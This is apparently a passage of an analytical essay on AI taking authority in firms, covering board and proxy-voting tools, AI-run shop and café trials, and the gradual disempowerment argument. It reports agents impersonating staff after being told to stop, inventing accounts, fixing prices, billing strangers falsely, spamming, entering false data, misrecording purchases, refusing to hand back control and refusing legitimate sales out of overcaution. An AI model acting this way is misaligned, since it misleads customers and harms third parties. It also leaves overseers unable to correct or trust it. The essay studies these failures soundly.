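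Doctors have also failed to benefit from good advice. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose and let half of the physicians consult GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it. Unfamiliarity with the tool, rather than distrust, may partly explain why access helped so little.

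These results are compatible with automation bias, because people can accept bad advice in some cases and reject good advice in others. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the algorithm's errors, but Dana's supervisor rarely sees any, because a packer whom the software wrongly selected is gone by the following week and has no chance to show the mistake by working well. Too much trust therefore seems the more likely problem in the supervisor's job, and too much distrust in a job such as sales forecasting, where mistakes show up in the next quarter's figures.

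Overriding software does not necessarily improve decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI alone did better than the humans alone, adding a human tended to make the results worse.

Such findings give companies a respectable reason to drop human review. That reason may be a good one for routine forecasts, but it is weaker for dismissals, where the reviewer must also hear the worker's side and answer for the result.

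### Directors and their AI tools

Directors have the most formal authority in a company but little time. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that many now use AI to get through their board papers, often without a formal policy. It also reports that Lloyds Banking Group was the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge using an AI agent for boardroom work. The bank's directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and prepare analysis before major meetings.

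Some uses of AI increase a board's control over management. One director asks an AI to argue against every acquisition the company proposes, which spares colleagues an awkward role and gives the board objections that management might not have raised. Another director now asks questions that they would never have asked before.

Summaries are riskier, although they seem like a more modest use of AI. A director who reads a ten-page summary of a 300-page board pack has let software decide which risks to mention. If all the directors read the same summary, none of them may notice what it left out. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, warned Birchall that relying on a tool few directors understand could lead to groupthink.

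Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. If half the directors favor a plan, half oppose it and they agree to follow the AI's opinion, the AI has in effect cast the deciding vote, though the minutes will show only that the directors voted.

Companies that sell AI to boards supplied much of this evidence. One of them, Board Intelligence, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, and 49% of the directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make. Boards that are not doing so may see no need, or may not have noticed that the question has arisen.

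Openly appointing an AI system attracts far more scrutiny than this informal use. The chief executive of Samruk-Kazyna says SKAI, the fund's AI director, voted on every item at its first board meeting. According to Birchall, Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

### AI and shareholder voting

Software may help choose a company's directors even though it cannot serve as one. Asset managers cast many of the votes in board elections on behalf of their clients, and a large manager votes at thousands of meetings a year. Most buy recommendations from proxy advisers. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate that business in the United States.

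The rise of proxy advisers shows how authority can move to a supplier over a few decades. Brian Daly, who heads the investment management division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described it in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. Regulators treated voting as part of an asset manager's duty to clients, and managers concluded that they had to vote on everything. Proxy advisers, which had started by selling research, expanded into handling the whole voting process. Many asset managers now follow an adviser's recommendations by default. They can override a default, but Daly noted that doing so takes a lot of effort in any situation.

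Daly admitted that the SEC had contributed to this by indicating, in letters since withdrawn, that asset managers could outsource votes to avoid their conflicts of interest. Daly is a critic of the advisers, and President Trump had ordered the SEC to examine them a few weeks earlier. But readers can accept his account of how defaults work without sharing his view of the advisers' politics.

That same month, JPMorgan's asset management arm said it was cutting ties with proxy advisers and would use its own AI platform, Proxy IQ, for votes at US companies. Proxy IQ analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for portfolio managers, according to an internal memo described by Private Banker International. Most reports put the arm's client assets at more than $7 trillion, though American Banker's *JPMorgan drops proxy advisory firms in favor of AI platform* gives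 $4 trillion. The firm may still use proxy advisers for foreign shares, according to Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*

The move could return some real authority to JPMorgan, since its own staff can set the criteria and inspect the system. Torrenzano (2026) argues in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that the bank may be replacing the old gatekeepers with itself, which could also be true. Individual portfolio managers are in much the same position as before, because they still receive a recommendation on each vote and have little time to question it.

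The first season of votes did not show a clear shift of influence from proxy advisers to AI. In *Staying Alive*, Carter, Carlock and colleagues (2026) compared votes at S&P 500 companies by ISS recommendation. Executive pay plans that ISS opposed received 28 percentage points less support than those it backed, compared with 26 points less in 2025. For shareholders' proposals on corporate governance, the gap narrowed from 35 points to 23. Carter and colleagues conclude that the influence of ISS has not declined, even though Wells Fargo has also adopted an AI voting tool. But in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026) judge that proxy advisers' recommendations became less decisive as investors relied more on their own analysis.

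The disagreement is partly about what a gap in votes can prove, since investors may vote with ISS because it persuaded them or because they already agreed. Aghion and Tirole suggest also judging real authority by whom people in the organization court. Carter and colleagues still advise companies to study ISS's policies before meeting their investors, so by that test ISS has kept much of its power.

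In most board elections, no adviser or program changes the outcome. Directors received an average of 95% of the votes at the companies Marchis-Mouren and Lapore studied, and ISS opposed only 3% of candidates in uncontested S&P 500 elections. An AI's recommendation would matter mainly in a close election or a vote on a disputed pay plan.

Daly sees AI agents as a promising replacement for the advisers because they could assess hundreds of companies' voting documents at almost no cost, but he says somebody must review their output. The model predicts that this review will be hard to sustain, since people tend to stop checking recommendations that are cheap and mostly sound.

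Outsiders may also find it harder to tell whether anyone is checking the software's recommendations. Daly asked whether clients should worry when an asset manager's votes on important matters nearly always match a proxy adviser's standard positions. Researchers can make that comparison because US funds publish their votes and ISS publishes its policies. In-house systems such as JPMorgan's Proxy IQ give their recommendations only to the firm's own portfolio managers, so only the firm can count how often the managers disagree with them.

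## What happened when AI agents were put in charge of businesses

In the cases described so far, software gained influence over decisions that people still formally made. Since 2025, a few organizations have deliberately put AI agents in charge of small businesses, with real money and mostly real customers. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them "real tools and real money", has run most of these trials. It began in 2023 and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. The results become outdated quickly, because developers have since replaced the models used in the earliest trials several times.

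### A shop in Anthropic's office

*Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Nearly all of the customers were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves when Claudius emailed them. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

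Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, and it refused orders for harmful ones. But it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes, more or less as a joke, Claudius quoted prices without doing any research and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. After an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because almost all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

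For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On March 31 it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not fully explain the episode. The company concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop, but that most of the failures looked fixable and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

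### An AI supervisor for the shopkeeper

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported the results that December in a follow-up post, also titled *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers, so a human checked every purchase.

Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making Claudius research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

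Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash, whose title of chief executive carried no legal office. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs only part of it.

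Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its chief executive, an AI agent that supervised the AI shopkeeper. Both agents ran on the same model, so the supervisor had much the same blind spots as the shopkeeper. Some nights the two exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, helped more, probably because it had a separate job.

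The agents also made mistakes about what they were allowed to do. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no power to hire and the wage was below California's minimum. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law prohibits. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee persuaded Claudius to announce that a colleague named Mihir had won the job of chief executive. Humans had to step in each time. Many human shop managers would not have known about the onion law either, but they would probably have understood that the vote was only about a name.

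Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage when Anthropic let them test both versions of the shop. The agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, Futurism reports. The reporters also persuaded it to give away snacks and the PlayStation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

Later agents seem harder to fool. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter from the hotel, and Vendo rejected it. But when dozens of requests came in at once, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event.

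A *Fortune* employee also asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. This is hard to interpret, because an agent that gave up control to any customer who asked would be easy to sabotage. The refusal would be much more worrying if Andon Labs had given the order.

### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

By mid-2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson considered running the office vending machine almost a solved problem, and told *Fortune* that he did not think humans could do much better. Andon Labs had moved on to businesses with staff.

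Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling home decor and other goods, opened in April 2026. Its AI agent, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves.

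Luna hired its staff without much trouble, but then made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. It forecast a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and they appear to have been right. In September, the news site SFGate found the shop without customers and losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One visit is weak evidence of the shop's sales, but Andon Labs has given little reason to think they are better than it suggests.

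The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and had instructions to be friendly, make a profit and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries.

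Running the café day to day went much worse. Some days Mona ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. It also bought 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account that the baristas put the odder purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

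By about May 12, the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its budget. Some of the spending was for setup, so the figures don't measure what the café loses in a normal month. Mona ordered the eggs in its first week of buying stock and the gloves by mid-May, so these purchases are weak evidence of how the café runs now.

In a more serious failure, which cost no money, Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing again in another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona may have lost track of the instruction or taken it to cover only the first employee. Either would be a problem for an owner who relies on being able to correct the manager.

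### Who hired the staff and who employed them

When the café needed a barista, the agent posted the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. It then instructed the staff through Slack. Lichtenberg describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers.

That is too strong, because Andon Labs was the legal employer at both the café and the store and guaranteed the workers' pay. (Il Sole 24 Ore names Andon Market as the employer of the store's staff, but even then the employer would be a business, not the agent.) Humans at Andon Labs also chose the models, set the budgets and told Mona to stop impersonating them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company kept formal authority over everything, while the agents had most of the real authority over whom to hire and what to buy.

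It is less clear whether the agents could dismiss anyone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, answers "technically yes", and adds that Luna would first try to work with the employee. But Andon Labs stated that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Both statements could be true if Luna can propose a dismissal and a human has to approve it. The employer's account deserves more weight, because an agent's description of its own powers is weak evidence.

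The workers mostly did as the agents asked, which, according to Simon, is what gives a manager authority. But they also caught mistakes the agents missed, as with the eggs, and the café would have done worse if the baristas had followed every instruction. The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labor authorities, which suggests that working conditions were acceptable. Andon Labs guaranteed wages and legal protections, however, so the inspection did not test the agent alone.

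### A simulated year with a vending machine

Real shops are slow and expensive to run, so Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes went badly wrong. A model would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then fall into a loop of irrelevant messages from which it rarely recovered.

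These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, filling up. That fits poorly with a later suggestion by Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs that Mona reordered things for the café because its earlier orders had dropped out of the window. The models were different, so Petersson may still be right about the gloves, but memory limits would not explain the eggs.

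The current version is harder. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and deal with late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is its bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. On September 23, 2026, the top of the ranking looked like this:

| Model | Average final balance |
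|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

The ranking predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better. Andon Labs calculates that the best Western score has risen by about $822 a month. It also estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra reached about a quarter of that, though an ordinary manager might also fall well short of it.

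A high score can also reflect bad conduct. The agent is told that only its bank balance counts. Andon Labs' post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 9, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved deceptively, that Opus 4.8 was better, and that Claude Fable 5 was a step back. The company thinks such models find ways to justify the behavior to themselves.

In another test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street. They could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States, so an agent that fixed prices in a real market could expose its company to prosecution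 while improving the company's results.

### Real money and no employees

Conduct was worse in a test with real money by Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests agents. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol $350, a phone app that was already on sale, and 24 hours to grow the business. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports a loss of $447, no new revenue and five new users. The agent made some sound changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

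In September 2026 the company repeated the trial with seven models. Each had $300, an unlocked computer, 72 hours and the instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, and then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Muse was asleep for more than 40 of the 72 hours.

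The agents spent about $360 on their businesses, while running the models cost around $2,800. At that price, an AI manager may not be cheap for a very small business, though the cost of a given level of performance has been falling fast.

The newest trial, which used the strongest models, began on November 30, 2026. Andon Labs let Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The agents chose what to sell and could create other agents to help them. They had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and email. The rules banned cold outreach and human help, and required delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). However, people seem to have handled at least some tasks that the agents passed on.

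All 15 businesses lost money, from $18 to $503 each, as the list in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows. The averages put the least active model first:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Fable 5.2 found real customers, mainly for funeral programs and for energy reports that builders need for permits, but then spent more on advertising than the sales brought in. Its funeral business made two sales and had the largest loss of the 15 businesses.

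Few human founders make a profit in their first three days, so a loss after 77 hours does not show that a business was a bad idea. The trial shows more about how the agents used their authority. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. Astra lost sales because it was cautious, but an owner might prefer a manager who asks too often to one who signs anything.

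Andon Labs concluded that the models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. The businesses ran on Pion, its own platform for autonomous companies, so it has an interest in good results. This makes the losses more believable than the claim that the models are getting close.

### Skyfall's three businesses

Skyfall AI, a startup in Toronto and San Francisco, wants to show that an AI system can take over a company that already has customers. *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported on July 20 that Skyfall would spend up to $1 million on a small software company and put an AI system in charge. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* called this system an AI CEO. According to Skyfall's investor NextView, humans would sign legal papers, set up the first systems and file the taxes, and the AI would do everything else, including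 pricing. The goal is to double the company's revenue in six months.

In November 2026 Skyfall announced that it had bought three businesses and was running them with a system called Steve. According to the announcement, a human owner still sets the direction and makes critical decisions. This gives Steve much less authority than the July plan would have, making it roughly a general manager or an assistant, depending on what counts as critical.

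Skyfall does not seem to have published results yet. Even if revenue doubles by May 2027, six months after the announcement, outsiders would need to know how often the owner intervened and how much Skyfall spent on the growth before they could credit Steve.

### Managerial work, clerical work and judgment

Running a business involves a lot of clerical work, such as filling in forms and keeping records, as well as decisions that commit money or direct people. One might expect agents to do the clerical part well and the managerial part badly. The trials with real customers don't divide so neatly:

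| Task | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Finding suppliers, getting permits, opening accounts | Clerical | Went well with Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) and Gemini (2026) |
| Keeping track of orders and stock | Clerical | Went badly with Gemini at the café and with Vendo (2026) |
| Setting prices | Managerial | Below cost with Sonnet 3.7, mostly profitable with Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 (2025) |
| Hiring | Managerial | Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini (2026) filled the jobs, but nobody has measured how well they chose |
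| Scheduling and instructing staff | Managerial | Sonnet 4.6 made scheduling errors, and baristas had to correct Gemini |
| Budgeting | Managerial | Gemini overspent on supplies and Fable 5.2 on advertising (2026) |
| Handling complaints and demands | Managerial | Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 gave too much away |

The agents succeeded mostly at tasks with a clear end where somebody else confirms the result, such as obtaining a permit. They did worst when a decision depended on many earlier ones, as with stock, or when it meant refusing somebody. Anthropic suspects that Claudius had trouble refusing people because models are trained to be helpful, which made it behave like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, this weakness may be fairly easy to fix, though Astra's refusals suggest that developers could overcorrect.

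None of these trials tested the harder judgments a manager makes in a larger firm, such as which of two projects to fund. The closest recent evidence is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which the research group Epoch AI published on November 17, 2026. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the way to that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests.

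Epoch's tasks involved research, not management, and its standard is probably higher than most employers'. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. But some of the weaknesses Epoch found would matter in almost any manager. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which would be a problem in a system that decides whose proposal a company adopts.

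## The argument that human control could erode gradually

The AI agents in these trials ran a few small businesses, many of which lost money. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns what could happen if such agents became better than human managers and most organizations adopted them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small, individually reasonable decisions, without any AI system seizing power. An 11-page version, *Position* (2025), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

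### The argument, premise by premise

1. Large institutions such as markets and governments currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these institutions in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the institutions cannot function without human work, thought and cooperation.
3. AI that does this work better or more cheaply removes the dependence, and with it much of the force behind people's deliberate choices.
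4. Institutions already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The economy, culture and the state shape one another, so a loss of human influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
6. If the losses go far enough, people will be unable to regain their influence, and eventually perhaps unable to secure basic necessities.

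The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Human work restrains institutions even when nobody designed it as a check. A company that wants to dump chemicals in a river needs employees to do it, and any of them can refuse or call a journalist. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If software did the dumping and AI companies paid most of the taxes, both restraints would weaken, although the environmental laws and the elections would still exist.

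The fifth premise is meant to explain why the usual remedies might fail. When companies harm people, voters can normally ask the state to step in. But a state that depends on AI companies for revenue has less reason to respond, and voters who get most of their news and entertainment from AI systems may not ask it to intervene. People might also come to see human decision-making as slow and error-prone, which would make further transfers of authority easier to defend.

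Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people control a shrinking share of a growing economy and may be richer than ever. In the absolute case, they can no longer get what they need, for example because they cannot outbid AI-run companies for land and energy. Relative disempowerment does not necessarily lead to absolute disempowerment, because a small share of a very large economy could still feed everyone.

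*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) questions the first premise, that today's institutions respond to people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If the premise overestimates this responsiveness, the rest of the argument would be affected, including the proposed remedies. This objection makes the scenario less novel, but not necessarily less worrying. If institutions already respond poorly to people, then people have less influence to lose but also fewer means of defending it.

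### Earlier versions by Christiano and Critch

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described much of this six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He began with the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. For example, a company can measure its profit more easily than whether its customers are better off. He argued that AI will be very good at improving whatever people can measure, so companies may earn their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors will still "own" the shares, but advisers will mislead them about what their money achieves.

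In Christiano's account, people fix such problems for a while by improving the measures, until the system becomes too complicated for humans to reason about. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". A second part of the essay covers AI systems that seek influence for themselves. In that scenario, military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens. They would keep their rank but lose their authority in Simon's sense, because nobody would accept their instructions.

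*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which technology firms sell "management assistant" software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff almost without them. It replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives, and companies that hold back from automating start to lose business. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or only appease them, and by the time people agree that there is a problem, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need but machines don't, such as drinking water.

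Critch also described versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or in which banks automate to keep up. The outcome is the same in each version because competition drives the process, no matter who carries out each step. Critch concluded that fixing one company or one AI system might not be enough, and that societies may also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

Competition explains why companies would drop human managers, but it doesn't explain why the surviving companies would stop serving their owners. A company whose software faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as fast. Christiano answers that developers might fail to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that gradual disempowerment could happen even if each AI system did roughly what its developer wanted.

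### The step through company management

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between firms could shift managerial authority to AI systems. They expect these systems to become better and faster than people at decisions about investment, supplies and the use of resources. A company that insisted on close human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage against one that gave its AI systems more authority, and might not survive.

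The argument assumes that software is good enough to follow and that human review costs more than it brings in. The first condition does not yet hold for running a whole business, to judge by the 15 online businesses that all lost money. It more plausibly holds for narrower decisions, such as setting prices and rosters. As for the second, managers have less reason to check software as it improves, even without a competitor.

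Some companies say they are removing managers partly because of AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites news reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025 and gave AI as a main reason in over half the cases. According to the reports, the cuts were concentrated in customer support, operations and middle management. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Companies may overstate AI's role in layoffs, because it is a more flattering explanation than having hired too many people.

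### Two firms and human review

Competition could push companies to drop human review even when they would all prefer to keep it. In an invented example, two parcel companies, Alder and Birch, use software to set prices, plan routes and choose whom to dismiss, and managers at both companies review the software's decisions. The numbers are annual profits in millions of dollars.

| | Birch keeps review | Birch drops review |
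|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps review** | 10 each | Alder 6, Birch 12 |
| **Alder drops review** | Alder 12, Birch 6 | 8 each |

Suppose two rival companies, Alder and Birch, each earn 10 when both have managers review AI decisions. If only one drops review, it can react faster and takes customers worth 4 from the other. A company without review also makes mistakes that review would have caught, and these cost 2 more than it saves on managers' salaries. If only Alder drops review, it earns 10 + 4 − 2 = 12 and Birch earns 10 − 4 = 6. If both drop it, neither gains customers and each earns 10 − 2 = 8.

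Alder does better without review whether Birch keeps it (12 instead of 10) or drops it (8 instead of 6). The same is true for Birch, so both drop review and end up with 8 each instead of 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here even though neither company has misjudged its software and each pays for its own mistakes.

Several real conditions would break the pattern:

- **Higher penalties.** If fines or damages added more than 2 to the cost of unreviewed mistakes, each company would keep its managers whatever the other did. The €825 million Dutch fine against Uber shows that such costs can be large.
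- **Loyal customers.** If the customers who switched were worth less than 2, dropping review would not pay. Long contracts could have this effect, and so could customers who prefer a company where a person decides.
- **A rule for both.** A law that required review would leave each company with 10, so both would have a reason to support it. It would help less against a foreign competitor that did not have to comply.
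- **A long relationship.** Suppose each company keeps review only as long as the other does. The one that drops it first gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so restraint pays unless the company cares little about the future. But each company has to be able to see whether the other's managers are really reviewing decisions, which is hard from outside.
- **Better software.** If unreviewed decisions were cheaper overall, both companies would earn more than 10 without review and there would be no dilemma. Review would disappear faster, and any harm would fall on people other than the owners.

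The last condition matters because human control can shrink without any trap. Companies may drop review simply because it no longer improves the results they care about.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give a formal version of such a trap, though theirs is about replacing workers rather than dropping review. When a company replaces a worker with AI, it saves *s*, but the worker then spends less, and the industry loses ℓ in sales. With *N* companies in the industry, the one that automated bears only ℓ/*N* of that loss. If each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate *k*, the company automates a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, which is more than the share that would maximize the industry's total profit, (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

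With the paper's illustrative values, where AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, companies in a market with very many competitors automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly. If there are only two companies, they automate one and a half times as much as would be best, and a monopolist doesn't automate too much at all. The excess grows as AI becomes more productive. Of the policies the paper examines, only a tax on automation eliminates it completely.

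The companies in this model decide only once, so they cannot reward each other's restraint over time. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated game in which two companies race to develop AI. A careless move advances a company by 1.5 steps and a safe one by 1, so the careless move gives an advantage in every round. But each careless move also raises the risk that the company loses everything when the game ends, which happens after nine rounds on average. Adding a similar delayed risk to the first model could make Alder keep its managers, provided its executives expected to still be there when any loss came.

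### Can owners still dismiss the software?

Company law puts owners in a strong position because shareholders can replace the board, and the board can switch the software off. The main exceptions would be companies with no human owners, which remain mostly theoretical.

The researcher Tom Davidson (2025) adds an economic argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If people stop earning wages, he reasons, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. They could have AI systems invest for them, as venture capitalists invest other people's money today. If AI systems did somehow earn wages, governments could tax them. Most people might end up with very little, but humans as a group would still have the money.

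Jan Kulveit replied in a comment on Davidson's essay that formal power can stop being real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Kulveit also pointed out that property rights depend on state enforcement, so people who live on investments would rely heavily on the state. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state.

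Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power slowly and peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. If that is right, owners would lose control only to something that could threaten them, and the scenario would look much more like an ordinary AI takeover.

Companies are a closer comparison than kings. Shareholders of large corporations have left most decisions to managers, without violence. Many savers now own shares through a fund whose manager votes as an adviser or a program recommends. This supports Kulveit's claim that a right to decide can lose its practical effect while remaining on paper. But shareholders still receive the profits, which supports Davidson. People could therefore lose control over what companies do long before they lose the income, if they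 ever lose it.

### Do bad decisions correct themselves?

An owner can notice that software is losing money without understanding how it works. A company whose software buys the wrong stock or drives away good staff will earn less than its rivals, and its owners will replace the software or go out of business. This is a serious objection, because the competition that is supposed to force companies to automate would also hurt those that automate badly.

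It works best when results show up quickly in the accounts and affect the company itself. It works less well in a case like Cigna's, where the company saved money and patients bore the cost of any wrong rejection. Similarly, the automated companies in Critch's story sell goods so cheaply that nobody can easily prove harm in court, because harm under US competition policy depends mainly on whether consumers are worse off.

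Market discipline therefore protects owners much better than it protects workers, patients or neighbors. This does not refute the fourth premise, since the companies would be pursuing rewards that already exist. It also suggests that companies run by software would keep serving their owners for a long time, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that everybody loses influence.

### Can people take the authority back?

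Davidson also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. They will understand it better once it has started, and they will have powerful AI to help them. A sudden seizure of power leaves no such time, so Davidson would work on preventing that first.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism from sociology. The scenario by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down. It portrays a society that slides toward catastrophe with no real opposition, although past technologies have provoked conflict and political movements. Because people also react to what they expect a technology to do, Jedlička thinks the greatest disruption may come before the most advanced AI, and calls this a "social singularity".

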